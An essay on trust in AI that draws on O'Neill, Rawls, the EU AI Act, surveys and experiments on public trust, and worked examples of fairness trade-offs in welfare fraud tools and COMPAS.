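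According to Hardin, enforcement can raise trust if the population recognises that trustworthiness has increased. If a regulator forces the manufacturer to retrain the triage program on women's records, patients' trust still depends on whether they hear the news and believe it.

Enforcement can also make good conduct weaker evidence of trustworthiness. In *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of research on trust in AI, Duenser and Douglas note that formal procedures can support trust when both sides accept them as legitimate, but can also make someone seem less trustworthy, because observers may attribute the person's good behaviour to the procedures. Ryan's employer, for example, treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions, so his staff cannot tell from his behaviour what he would do if the sanctions ended.

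A patient might not care why a manufacturer tested its program on women, so long as it did. Motives matter more where inspectors do not look. If the manufacturer notices a weakness that no rule requires it to report, the threat of a fine gives it no reason to disclose it, and patients depend on the character of the people who work there. Enforced trustworthiness is therefore most useful against dangers that legislators foresaw.

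Enforcement may produce trust, or it may make trust less necessary. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill (2002) says that people who have guarantees or proofs do not need to trust. But she thinks guarantees are always incomplete. Auditors check the accounts and police investigate crimes, and the public then has to ask whether the auditors and the police are trustworthy. A patient who relies on the AI Act to keep bad programs out of hospitals has moved some of her trust from the manufacturer to the people who enforce the Act. This may be an improvement, since a regulator has less to gain from the program's sale, but the law cannot make her trust the regulator either.

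### Better-placed trust rather than more trust

O'Neill thinks that politicians who want to "rebuild trust" have chosen the wrong goal. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." People who gave Madoff their savings trusted him too much. She would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy, so refusing trust can be as much of a success as giving it.

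The two goals can diverge considerably. Suppose hospitals offer two AI systems to 1,000 people each, one that errs in 2% of cases and another that errs in 30%. Everyone who accepts a system acts on its result.

| Who accepts | Total who accept | People who act on an error |
|---|---|---|
| Half accept each system | 1,000 | 10 + 150 = 160 |
| A campaign lifts acceptance of both to 80% | 1,600 | 16 + 240 = 256 |
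| 90% accept the good system and 10% the bad one | 1,000 | 18 + 30 = 48 |

The campaign leads 600 more people to accept AI, and 96 more people act on an error. When people can tell the systems apart, only 48 in total act on an error, although acceptance is 50%, the same as at the start. A poll asking all 2,000 people whether they accepted AI would therefore give the same result in the first and third situations.

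The table counts only harm, but the campaign also gives 1,344 people a correct result, compared with 952 when people choose well. Whether that makes it worthwhile depends on what happens to the people who refuse to use the systems. Suppose they see a doctor who errs in 10% of cases. Including the doctor's errors, 260 of the 2,000 people receive a wrong answer at the start, 296 after the campaign and 148 when people choose well. If the doctor errs in more than 16% of cases, the campaign reduces the total number of errors, so raising trust indiscriminately can be better than doing nothing. But it beats well-placed trust only if the doctor errs in more than about 35% of cases. The doctor would then be worse than even the bad system, so patients would be wrong to refuse either system.

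The harder problem is how people could learn to accept the good system and refuse the bad one. Experience helps, but slowly. A patient might think it equally likely that her clinic has bought the good system or the bad one. A correct result should raise her confidence that it is the good one only from 50% to 58%, because the bad system is also right 70% of the time. She would need nine correct results in a row to be 95% confident. But a single error should lower her confidence from 50% to about 6%, because the bad system errs fifteen times as often.

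O'Neill repeats the common observation that trust is hard to earn and easy to lose. People faced with these two systems would be reasonable to gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. This pattern may also explain part of what psychologists call algorithm aversion. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022), a survey of the field, quotes research that found people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. This could be prejudice, or it could be a sensible guess that a program will repeat its mistake on every similar case.

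Few patients will use a diagnostic program often enough to judge its accuracy, and many will never learn whether its result was correct. They have to rely on people who have tracked its results, and O'Neill thinks systems of accountability should help with this. Such systems can give people a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system may provide the reason without providing usable evidence. Institutional reports are often too dense for the public to use, while simplified versions can mislead. For example, a league table that ranks schools by average exam passes treats marks in all subjects as equivalent, which many people doubt they are.

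O'Neill wants evidence that people can question. She thinks well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, in which people trace a specific claim to its source and check it. Where the subject is too technical for them, those called to account should answer to independent people who have the time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it. The woman in the emergency department could not have assessed the triage program's training data, but she or a patients' group could have asked whether anyone outside the company had compared the program's rankings of women with their eventual diagnoses, and what the comparison showed.

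This is hard for people who are ill or busy, and O'Neill concedes that checking is demanding and that the public often can't do it. Her goal is better than "more trust", but her argument doesn't show how many people could reach it.

### Use without a choice

O'Neill accepts people's use of something as evidence that they trust it when they have alternatives. People who seriously distrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, so she gives more weight to the fact that nearly everyone drinks from the tap than to complaints about water companies. Where people have no choice, she thinks their actions are poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Companies and governments that take rising use of AI as a sign of trust may therefore be mistaken where people cannot avoid using it.

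Her inference is a little hasty even for tap water. Someone may drink it because boiling is a nuisance and the risk seems small, which shows reliance but hardly trust in the company. For many public services, use does not show even that much. Knowles and colleagues distinguish the users of an AI system from its subjects, who are affected by it without having chosen it and cannot stop using it. In the case of the triage program, the nurse is a user and the patient is a subject. Laux and colleagues add that citizens will often have to use public services, and pay for them through taxes or insurance premiums, whether or not they want AI involved. If a welfare office uses an algorithm to process claims and offers no other way to apply, asking applicants for consent is meaningless.

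The number of people whose claims go through the algorithm then depends on how many people need benefits and which offices have bought the software. In the public services where the White Paper called for rapid deployment, uptake could reach 100% while most citizens distrusted every system involved. Duenser and Douglas note that employees, too, may have to use technology from developers they do not trust.

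O'Neill also distrusts the remaining evidence, which is what people say. Many people who tell pollsters they do not trust the police still call them when trouble threatens. If what people say is unreliable when they have a choice, she sees no reason to think it reliable when they have none. Citizens can also criticise a system publicly. According to Laux and colleagues, public criticism in the Netherlands helped end the use of algorithms that predicted welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods. That criticism is better evidence of distrust than any figure for use.

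A hospital that wanted to know whether its patients trusted the triage program could offer them an assessment by a nurse who does not see the program's ranking, and count how many chose it. The count could understate distrust, since some distrustful patients would stay with the program to save time or to avoid seeming difficult. The nurse assessments would also cost money, which gives the hospital a reason not to find out whether patients trust the program.

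### What experiments have found

Laux and colleagues asked whether the AI Act, then a proposal, could foster well-placed trust in the public sector's use of AI. In April 2022 they searched two large academic databases and found 541 different papers. They kept 71, of which 38 mainly argued about what ought to be done and 33 were empirical. Only nine of the empirical papers examined what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI, and could therefore be compared.

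Laux and colleagues report that none of these nine studies had EU citizens as participants. One of them describes research by British public institutions published in 2016, when the United Kingdom was still a member, so the claim holds only for the EU's current membership. The studies are still a weak basis for predicting how people in 27 countries will respond to a law. All nine also predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which far more people had used an AI system themselves.

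Kennedy and colleagues studied how much weight people gave to different sources of advice when predicting geopolitical events and criminal reoffending. Participants gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from humans, including experts. They also gave more weight to an expert who had consulted an algorithm than to one who had not. They preferred algorithms that used more data and more variables, and those provided by a prestigious university rather than a private company. Knowing how the algorithm worked made little difference.

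Yalcin and colleagues asked US residents how much they trusted human and algorithmic judges, combining ratings of trustworthiness, fairness, predictability and freedom from bias into one measure. They also asked whether people would be willing to take a case to court. Participants recognised that algorithmic judges might be faster and cheaper, but trusted them less than human judges and were less willing to submit a case to them. Technical complications in a case reduced trust in human judges but not in algorithmic ones, while emotional complications reduced trust in both.

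Both results can be right. A person can ignore advice but not a judge's decision. Kennedy and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to a forecast, which is close to reliance. Yalcin and colleagues used a measure that included fairness and freedom from bias, which people expect of someone with authority over them. Hospital patients could therefore be happy for a doctor to consult a program but unhappy for the program to decide who waits. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

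Aoki ran two experiments in Japan on initial trust, the trust people have in a system before they use it. The first was about chatbots that answer the public's questions for the government. People trusted the chatbots less on parental support than on tax or on sorting household waste. Aoki reasoned that advising parents takes judgement and empathy, while answers about waste are easier to program. Telling people why the government was introducing chatbots had small effects, though trust rose when the stated reasons were direct benefits to citizens, such as prompt replies of uniform quality.

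In the second experiment, conducted online, an AI system helped draw up plans for people who needed nursing care. Aoki told some participants that a human was still involved in the decision. They were more likely than participants who were not told this to trust the AI-assisted plan over one made without AI. Stating the system's purpose had no clear effect.

Because Aoki varied what participants heard, the result is evidence that a statement about human involvement causes trust to rise. It doesn't show that the involvement itself has this effect. Laux and colleagues conclude that trust in AI may be gameable, since the assurance could raise trust even if the human has little or no effect on the decision. The triage hospital could truthfully have told patients that a nurse was in the loop. But she had stopped checking the rankings, so the statement would have raised patients' trust without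 making it more warranted.

Wang and colleagues surveyed Chinese taxpayers who had just used a voice robot called Tax Baby and found no significant relationship between using it and trusting the government. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans and found that their trust in the organisations that might develop and manage AI did not predict whether they supported its development. This seems to count against the Commission's view that trust leads to uptake, although supporting AI development in general differs from agreeing to use a particular system.

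Laux and colleagues conclude that the AI Act by itself may well be unable to engineer trust in AI in public services. The nine studies show that trust varies with the task and with who is in charge, which a general law can hardly allow for. But they do not show that a law would fail, because none of them, as the review describes them, tested the effect of a law on AI. The evidence supports uncertainty more strongly than pessimism. (The review also has a legal argument, that the Act treats acceptable risk as if it were trustworthiness, which does not depend on any of these experiments.)

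### Openness and the reports on animal research

The expert group made transparency one of its seven requirements, and many researchers assume that it builds trust, but the evidence is mixed. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers on trust and AI ethics, 108 of which discussed trust in connection with transparency and explanations. Explanations increased people's willingness to trust AI in some studies, but transparency had negative effects in others.

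O'Neill suspects that openness can do harm. She says trust seems to have fallen as transparency has increased, and suggests possible reasons. People who know their words will become public may write blander reports or massage the truth, and a flood of unsorted information can add to uncertainty. She makes a similar argument about accountability. Britain spent decades subjecting professionals to more targets and audits, and polls mostly showed trust in them falling. If that happened elsewhere, she says, people would assume they had the wrong remedy.

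But the fact that trust fell as audits increased does not show that audits caused the fall. Falling trust may have led politicians to demand more audits, or newspaper stories about scandals may have caused both. O'Neill's argument is also weakened by her own view that polls are not good evidence that people trust less. She partly avoids this problem by judging accountability by its advocates' own standards, according to which public trust should have revived. That is a fair objection to their position, but it does not show that audits reduced anyone's trust.

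One of O'Neill's examples involves the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which requires the UK government to inform Parliament about the licensed use of animals in experiments. The government does this in an annual statistical report. Laux and colleagues, citing a 2002 book by O'Neill, write that these reports were meant to increase trustworthiness through transparency but seemingly only increased mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry.

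Surveys from the following years point the other way. Ipsos MORI (2010) compiled repeated polls of about 1,000 British adults. The share who said they lacked trust in the system that regulates animal experiments fell from 64% in 1999 to 50% in 2002, 36% in 2005 and 32% in 2009. Over the same period, the share who trusted scientists not to cause the animals unnecessary suffering rose from 29% to 48%, and the share who expected the rules to be well enforced rose from 29% to 52%. Parliament was entitled to its reports throughout.

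This does not refute O'Neill directly. The series began thirteen years after the Act, so mistrust could have risen before the first poll, and she was writing in 2002, when half of the public still lacked trust in the system. The polls also cannot show that the reports raised trust later. Understanding Animal Research's *UK public attitudes* (2010), a commentary from a group that promotes public acceptance of animal research, suggests that revulsion at violent animal rights activists may have strengthened support, and that scientists had also begun to communicate better. Later polls cannot settle this either, because Ipsos MORI changed the questions, and its *Attitudes to animal research in 2018* (2019) warns against direct comparison with the earlier polls.

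The reports may have had very little effect on trust either way. In 2009 only about one in ten people told Ipsos MORI that they knew a great deal or a fair amount about the government's efforts to improve the welfare of laboratory animals. Few of the rest are likely to have read a statistical report to Parliament. The example is therefore weak evidence that transparency backfires. It fits Hardin's condition better, because people have no reason to change their minds over a measure they haven't noticed.

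The failures of transparency do not show that secrecy would win more trust, an inference Laux and colleagues call a grave fallacy. Citizens who took part in a design workshop on public-sector AI asked for transparency and explanations, and people may be entitled to both even if their trust does not rise. An honest account of the triage program's record with women should have reduced women's trust in it, and on O'Neill's view that would have been a success.

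### Surveys and the question of cause

The largest recent survey of trust in AI in general is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the key findings printed in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

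This counts against any simple claim that people need to trust AI before they will use it. Distrust may still have an effect, because people who distrust AI might use it more, or for more important things, if they trusted it. The same findings suggest that many people rely on AI carelessly. Sixty-six percent relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. A campaign to increase trust would probably make things worse for these people.

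People asked whether they are willing to trust "AI systems" also have to average their judgements of spam filters, chatbots and hospital triage. O'Neill points out that she might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and that she has to average such judgements to answer a pollster. More specific questions can still produce puzzling answers. In the 2009 poll on animal research, 63% trusted inspectors to uncover any misconduct, yet 65% would not have been surprised to learn of secret experiments without a licence. At least 28% must have held both views. They may have thought that inspectors catch offenders eventually, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable.

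Of the respondents in the 47 countries, 70% believed that AI needs regulation. Only 43% thought the existing rules were adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, another summary of the findings. These figures don't show that people would trust AI once better laws were in place, though legislators could easily read them that way. Some respondents may want regulation because they expect AI companies to behave badly, and they could still expect that after a law has passed.

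Laux and colleagues report that research on other technologies finds a strong correlation between trusting the institutions that manage a risk and finding the risk acceptable, with evidence that each can cause the other. If trust in the institutions makes people accept the risk, citizens will have to trust the AI Act and those who apply it before the Act can reassure them. If people trust the institutions because they already accept the technology, their experience of AI will matter more than the law. Both may also come from a general liking for the technology, in which case raising one would not necessarily raise the other.

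An experiment could separate these possibilities better than another survey. Researchers could offer patients either a good system or a bad one, and truthfully tell a random half of each group that a law governs such systems and how officials enforce it. If acceptance was higher among the patients who heard about the law, the information would have caused the difference. If acceptance rose only for the good system, the law would be helping patients place their trust well. If it rose equally for both systems, telling patients about the law would have had the same effect as the campaign that took the number acting on an error from 160 to 256.

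## Whose standard of trustworthiness, when people disagree about values

Choosing between a diagnostic system that errs in 2% of cases and one that errs in 30% is easy, because nobody wants a wrong diagnosis. Systems that judge people are often harder to compare. Suppose a welfare office uses a risk tool to decide which applications to investigate. One applicant wants to be sure that the tool doesn't single out people like her. Another objects to the office combing through his records at all, while a taxpayer wants the tool to find as many improper claims as possible. All three could agree on every fact about the tool and still disagree about whether it deserves their trust.

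The argument from pluralism turns this disagreement into an objection to trustworthy AI as a policy goal:

1. To trust a system that judges people is to expect it to respect what one cares about.
2. Reasonable people rank fairness, privacy, safety and liberty differently.
3. Where these values conflict, a system has to apply one ranking to everyone.
4. Therefore, no system can deserve everyone's trust on the same grounds.

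If the argument is sound, the EU can still require AI systems to meet a standard, but it can't call that standard "trustworthiness" without taking sides among citizens who disagree in good faith.

Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025) support the premise about trust in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, describing trust as "rooted in shared values and obligations". They share the sceptics' doubts about trusting machines, but this hardly weakens the argument, since the welfare office has to decide which values the tool will favour even if applicants are really trusting the office. The premise is much less plausible where a machine judges nobody, because people can trust such things without considering values, as Nguyen's climber trusts her rope.

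The argument depends on how much respect for a person's values trust requires. It is more plausible that people expect their values to receive decent weight than that they expect others to rank values exactly as they do. Hardly anyone could trust a spouse by the stricter standard. But a tool might give decent weight to everybody's values, and then the argument's conclusion doesn't follow. Several replies to the argument rely on this possibility.

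### Disagreement in good faith

The premise about reasonable people draws on the American philosopher John Rawls. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) starts from what he calls the fact of reasonable pluralism. Citizens of a democracy hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral outlooks, or "comprehensive doctrines", which he considers "the normal result of its culture of free institutions". He does not expect further debate to bring these outlooks together. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* describes his view that uniting a society behind one of them would take oppressive state power.

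Rawls attributed such disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgment. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* describes these as factors that lead people to incompatible conceptions of the good even when they use their moral powers diligently. One such factor is that people's experiences differ. An applicant who once lost her benefits for months over a false accusation will probably worry more about false alarms than an official who has spent a career uncovering fraud, even if neither has made a mistake.

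"Reasonable" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. For Rawls, reasonable citizens offer one another fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, even when this goes against their own interests, provided that others do too. Someone who wants the welfare office to pursue members of a religion he dislikes is not reasonable in this sense. The argument from pluralism therefore requires the office to satisfy everyone who is willing to live with others on fair terms, but no one else.

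Rawls thought that citizens who disagree about values could still govern themselves together. He argued that when they use political power over one another, they should offer reasons that others, as free and equal citizens, might reasonably accept. It is not enough that others can understand the reasons. Rawls points out that Servetus, a 16th-century theologian, could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake.

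Applying this to AI stretches Rawls's theory a little. He was writing about how judges, officials and candidates for office debate constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and he left companies and associations to reason in their own ways. His subject is fairly close to a government tool that decides whom to investigate, but not to a program that recommends films. The argument from pluralism applies his description of disagreement to areas where he did not ask citizens to share a standard.

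Rawls observes that even people who accept the same political values differ in how they "order, or balance" them. This difference matters more for AI than the contrast between religions. A devout applicant and an atheist inspector could both accept the expert group's seven requirements and still disagree about what to do when two of them conflict.

### A tool that cannot be fair in every sense

An example with numbers makes it easier to see why a system has to favour one value over another. Suppose that 1,000 younger people and 1,000 older people apply for benefits, and that 500 of the younger applicants and 200 of the older ones have made claims that break the rules. In both groups, the tool finds 80% of these cases and 80% of its alarms are right.

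Among the younger applicants, the tool finds 400 cases. One alarm in five is false, so it also raises 100 false alarms, which affect 20% of the 500 innocent younger applicants. Among the older applicants, it finds 160 cases and raises 40 false alarms, which affect 5% of the 800 innocent applicants. An innocent younger applicant is therefore four times as likely to be investigated as an innocent older one, even though an alarm is equally reliable in both groups.

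Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship. If p is the share of true cases in a group, v the share of alarms that are right, and d the share of true cases that the tool finds, then

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d

In the example, (1 − v)/v is 0.25 and d is 0.8 for both groups, but p/(1 − p) is 1 for the younger applicants and 0.25 for the older ones, so their false-alarm rates are 20% and 5%. If p differs between groups, a tool with the same v and d for both must have different false-alarm rates, unless it raises no false alarms or finds no cases.

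The office can equalise the false-alarm rates if it gives up something else. It could ignore the tool for 200 randomly chosen older applicants and flag 160 of them, which on average raises the older group's rate to 20% without finding any more cases. It could cancel three in four of the alarms about younger applicants, again at random. Or it could drop the tool and investigate 700 applicants at random, as many as the tool flags. Each cell of the table gives the younger group's figure first, except in the last column.

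| What the office does | True cases found | Innocent people flagged | Alarms that are right | Innocent people flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool as built | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% | 80% / 80% | 140 |
| Flags more older applicants | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 50% | 260 |
| Cancels alarms about younger applicants | 20% / 80% | 5% / 5% | 80% / 80% | 65 |
| Investigates 700 people at random | 35% / 35% | 35% / 35% | 50% / 20% | 455 |

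Flagging more older applicants sends inspectors to 120 more innocent people and spares nobody. Many people will think equality achieved this way is worthless. Others will say that a group that bears most of the suspicion has grounds for complaint whatever the totals are. Cancelling alarms spares 75 innocent younger people, but the office then misses 300 more cases, and older people whose claims break the rules are four times as likely to be caught as younger ones. Random checks affect more than three times as many innocent people as the tool does, but they treat every applicant alike and don't require profiling, so someone who puts privacy first could reasonably prefer them.

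A better tool would help, and an office that hasn't tried to build one can't use an equation as an excuse. But greater accuracy might not end the dispute. If the tool found the same 400 cases among the younger applicants with only 25 false alarms, both groups would have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but alarms would be right 94% of the time for younger people and only 80% for older people. People may also disagree partly about facts. A real office knows only the cases it has found, so if inspectors used to check younger people more often, its records will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

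People have already had this argument over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. As Chouldechova recounts, the news organisation ProPublica presented the tool's unequal error rates as evidence of racial bias. It wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend much more often than it did for white defendants. According to *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017), the makers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both races. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that was equally reliable in this sense had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

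Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give people scores instead of a yes or no. A tool is calibrated if a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. Calibration conflicts with giving people who don't have the predicted outcome the same average score in every group, and with doing the same for people who do have it. A tool that isn't calibrated can meet both of these other conditions.

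The mathematics shows that somebody has to choose between kinds of fairness, but not that reasonable people will choose differently. The COMPAS dispute is some evidence that they do, although COMPAS's makers had a commercial reason to prefer the measure on which it did well.

Amsterdam developed Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation, not to sell. The city revised the tool after tests revealed bias, then scrapped it when some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot. This account comes from the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Officials had followed emerging best practices, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the tool, on a Dutch government website, lists three impact assessments. The failure doesn't prove that a fair tool for the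 job is impossible, but no assessment could have determined how much bias against women was acceptable in exchange for less bias against someone else.

### Trade-offs without a ranking

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on automated decision-making, raised this problem in early 2019, when the expert group was consulting the public on its draft Guidelines. It wrote a response with members of a Swiss research programme, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, in which Michele Loi complained that the draft had no procedure for weighting its principles or settling disputes about which should come first. Loi did not ask the group to impose a ranking, and accepted that any single ethical framework would be more controversial than a list. Loi asked the group to give some indication of how to assess trade-offs or, failing that, to admit openly that the list had limits and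 that people would need to deliberate about them.

Fairness was one of Loi's examples. The draft called for the positives and negatives of AI to be "evenly distributed". For prisoners seeking parole, this could mean giving women and men the same chance of release, or giving the same chance to women and men who would not reoffend. Enforcing either can make predictions of reoffending less accurate for one sex than for the other, and the draft did not mention this conflict.

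Loi also thought that "getting rid of bias" was not a sensible goal, because an institution that makes decisions from statistics has to choose which biases to accept, and should do so publicly. It has to choose even when its data are correct. Suppose an online learning platform's records accurately show that women choose science subjects less often than men. A program that learns from these records and recommends science mainly to men has made no factual error, but society may still object.

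The expert group said more about trade-offs in the final text, where it placed them under the requirement of accountability, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It also exempted a few rights, such as human dignity, from any balancing. For everything else, the pilot assessment list, quoted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, includes a question about whether organisations have a way to identify the interests and values at stake. This is followed by "How do you decide on such trade-offs?" and a question about whether the organisation documented the decision.

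A welfare office that used the tool as built and one that replaced it with random checks could both answer those questions impeccably. An applicant who could get hold of the documents would learn which values each office had favoured. That is useful, but the Guidelines gave neither office a reason to think the other had chosen wrongly, and both could describe what they did as trustworthy.

The word had also taken on many meanings outside the EU. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (2022), Karoline Reinhardt examined roughly 100 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and research institutions. The guidelines linked trustworthiness to transparency, accountability and safety, but also to economic growth, women's economic empowerment and, in health care, an algorithm's success rate. Reinhardt found no principle that all the guidelines treated as part of trustworthiness.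 She concluded that the notion risked becoming an "umbrella term" for whatever people consider good. Her sample leaned towards documents in English, so the full range of meanings may be wider.

Umbrella terms can be useful. "Good health" covers eyesight, digestion and sleep, and doctors manage without ranking them. Such a term becomes a problem when an organisation has to trade some of one quality for more of another and the term doesn't show which it chose. Reinhardt warns that unranked principles make cherry-picking easy. A developer can follow whichever principle is convenient, and users won't know which ones the developer left out.

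Reinhardt mentions several ways to handle these conflicts but does not choose between them. One is to shorten the list of principles. This would reduce the number of conflicts, but it wouldn't help the welfare office, whose problem arises within the single principle of fairness. Another is to rank the principles strictly, so that a higher one always takes precedence. Developers would then know what to do, but very few people rank values that way. An office that put equal false-alarm rates first would have to accept any number of missed cases to remove a tiny difference between the groups. Reinhardt's most drastic option is to question whether trustworthiness is a suitable concept for AI at all, and she suspects that binding standards and audits may be needed more than additional trust.

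### Disagreement about what trust is

People who rank values in the same order may still disagree about what would make a system worthy of trust. Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, trace the lack of an agreed definition of trustworthy AI to conflicting worldviews. Their paper grew out of discussions among the heads of research institutes at George Washington University. They call trust a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that several groups use together although each interprets it differently, and they distinguish four interpretations. Applied to the welfare tool, these might lead people to ask quite different things:

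- On the technocratic view, trust is a matter of measurement, so the office should publish the tool's error rates.
- On the relational view, trust depends on people's agency and on a social contract between them. The office should show how it listens to applicants and answers them.
- The critical view sets trust against power. Its adherents would want to know who gains from the tool and what applicants can do if the office abuses it.
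- The pragmatic view equates trust with what the paper calls "pedestrian verification", which presumably means ordinary, everyday checking. A caseworker should be able to compare an alarm with the applicant's file.

An office could do all of this, so the four views don't always conflict, but they do when people with one view accept evidence that people with another dismiss. For example, someone who worries about the office's power will be unimpressed by error rates that the office measured itself. Broniatowski and colleagues want a framework that acknowledges these contradictions instead of choosing one view. A conversation at a single American university can't show how common each view is, or whether there are only four.

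Alexa Alice Joubin, the paper's second author, holds the relational view. According to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), she thinks trust grows out of taking part in processes and exchanges and is not a simple property of a machine. *Trust Issues* (2025), a Data & Society anthology, also treats trust as "a relation and a process".

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, develop a relational account of trust from African philosophy, especially Ubuntu, a family of ideas in which people become persons through relationships with others. They criticise the EU for treating trust as something that developers can design into a system and officials can evaluate. They see trust as a moral relationship that people build over time and have to repair when someone falls short.

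The approaches differ in who sets the standard. One of their examples is a program that helps doctors decide when to prescribe antibiotics. Before anyone builds it, patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers would discuss what it should achieve, including how to balance rapid treatment against the danger of breeding resistant bacteria. Together they would choose the data and decide what counts as success. Under the EU's approach, a developer can instead start with the list of requirements and consult people about how to meet them.

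Amugongo and colleagues also want different values on the list. They would replace the expert group's respect for human autonomy with "respect for persons", which covers people's ties to their communities as well as their individual choices. They want communities to vet AI systems and give collective consent. A community could then refuse a program that an individual patient would have used. Amugongo and colleagues also want individuals to be able to withdraw their data, but this doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail in such a case.

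Amugongo and colleagues somewhat overstate their contrast with the EU, because the expert group also asked developers to involve the people a system affects. But the group made participation only one part of one requirement, while Amugongo and colleagues base their whole approach on it. They offer worked scenarios rather than trials, so we don't yet know whether their method produces more trust or better prescriptions. Ubuntu is not a neutral standard either. They say that relational theories of trust apply universally, whatever the system is for, but someone who moved to a city to escape her community's judgement might reasonably disagree.

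In a conference talk on 9 July, Daniel Wilson (2026) of the University of Auckland criticised the assumption that different cultures already agree on the principles of trustworthy AI. People who believe this can conclude that developers only need to build trustworthy AI and put it in front of people, without asking communities what would make it trustworthy for them. They can also conclude that anyone who remains sceptical is being irrational. Wilson disputes these claims by pointing to the variety of worldviews people hold.

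The assumption he attacks has some support. Amugongo and colleagues note that 193 states adopted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. But states can adopt the same words and apply them very differently. In the dispute about COMPAS, everyone favoured fairness but disagreed about what it required. Even if everyone agreed on a list of principles, developers would still have to ask people how they rank them.

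### Shared rights and shared reasons

Defenders of the EU's approach can answer that Europeans do have a common standard, because every member state has accepted the fundamental rights behind the expert group's principles. Defenders who say this partly reject the premise that people rank values differently. On their view, people disagree about a great deal but agree that some things come first, and a system that respects those things has earned a basic kind of trust from everyone.

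Rights do exclude some tools. An office may not flag people for their religion or punish them without letting them contest the decision. Amugongo and colleagues criticize Western frameworks but accept that human rights can guide AI across cultures, though they doubt that rights fully address newer problems such as predictive policing.

Rights are harder to use for choosing between the rows of the table. A lawyer for the younger applicants could argue that the tool as built discriminates against them, because it flags innocent younger people at four times the rate of innocent older people. If the office responded by flagging more older applicants, a lawyer for that group could argue that it was now investigating them on much weaker evidence. Both would be appealing to the same right. A court could decide between them, but because the two sides did not share a standard, the losing side would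 have to accept the ruling on the basis of how the court reached it.

A tool that meets the minimum standard of violating nobody's rights should not be banned, but an applicant may want much more than that before she trusts it.

Rawls's own answer to disagreement goes further than a list of rights. He thought that people with different religious, moral and philosophical doctrines could support the same political principles, each for their own reasons, and he called this an overlapping consensus. For example, a Catholic might believe that the welfare office owes innocent applicants an apology because every person has a God-given dignity, while a utilitarian might believe it because apologies do more good than harm.

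One reply is that people who rank values differently in their religions and philosophies need not do so when they set public standards. It may still be true that no system can deserve everyone's trust on the same grounds, but this would matter little to a policymaker, because the same system could deserve everyone's trust on many different grounds.

The weakness is in Rawls's remark about balancing. He expected citizens to hold a family of political conceptions that weigh the same public values differently. The taxpayer can cite the proper use of public money, and the innocent applicant can cite equal treatment, without either appealing to religion or a theory of the good life. Rawls's test of reciprocity doesn't decide between them either. An official could tell the innocent younger applicant that alarms are equally reliable for everyone. She would understand this reason, as Servetus understood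 Calvin's, but the parties dispute whether she could reasonably accept it. Some critics also start from Rawls's own premises. *Taking reasonable pluralism seriously* (Freyenhagen, 2011), for example, argues that Rawls's strategy for justifying political principles fails.

### Fair procedures and separate standards

If people can't agree on a ranking, they might agree on how to choose one. A city council could publish the table, hear from applicants and inspectors, vote for one of the rows and review the decision after a year. Rawls thought that if officials and citizens argue in terms others could reasonably accept, the law a majority passes binds even those who think a different law would be more reasonable. Loi similarly calls for choices about bias to be publicly legitimised.

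If this reply is right, the premise about trust is false, because people can trust a system that doesn't reflect their own ranking, so long as they had a fair say and can try again. But people can accept a duty to comply with a system without trusting it. An innocent younger applicant who was outvoted may accept that she has to let the inspectors in, and still believe that the tool treats people like her unjustly. At most, she might trust the council to apply its rule honestly. That is real progress, but it is trust in the council rather than in the tool.

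It may also be hard to give people a fair say. In research reported in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, welfare recipients were clearly opposed to AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted it, even when paid for accurate guesses. If a council of people who have never claimed benefits decides for those who have, it will probably misjudge what they would accept. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the development of such systems.

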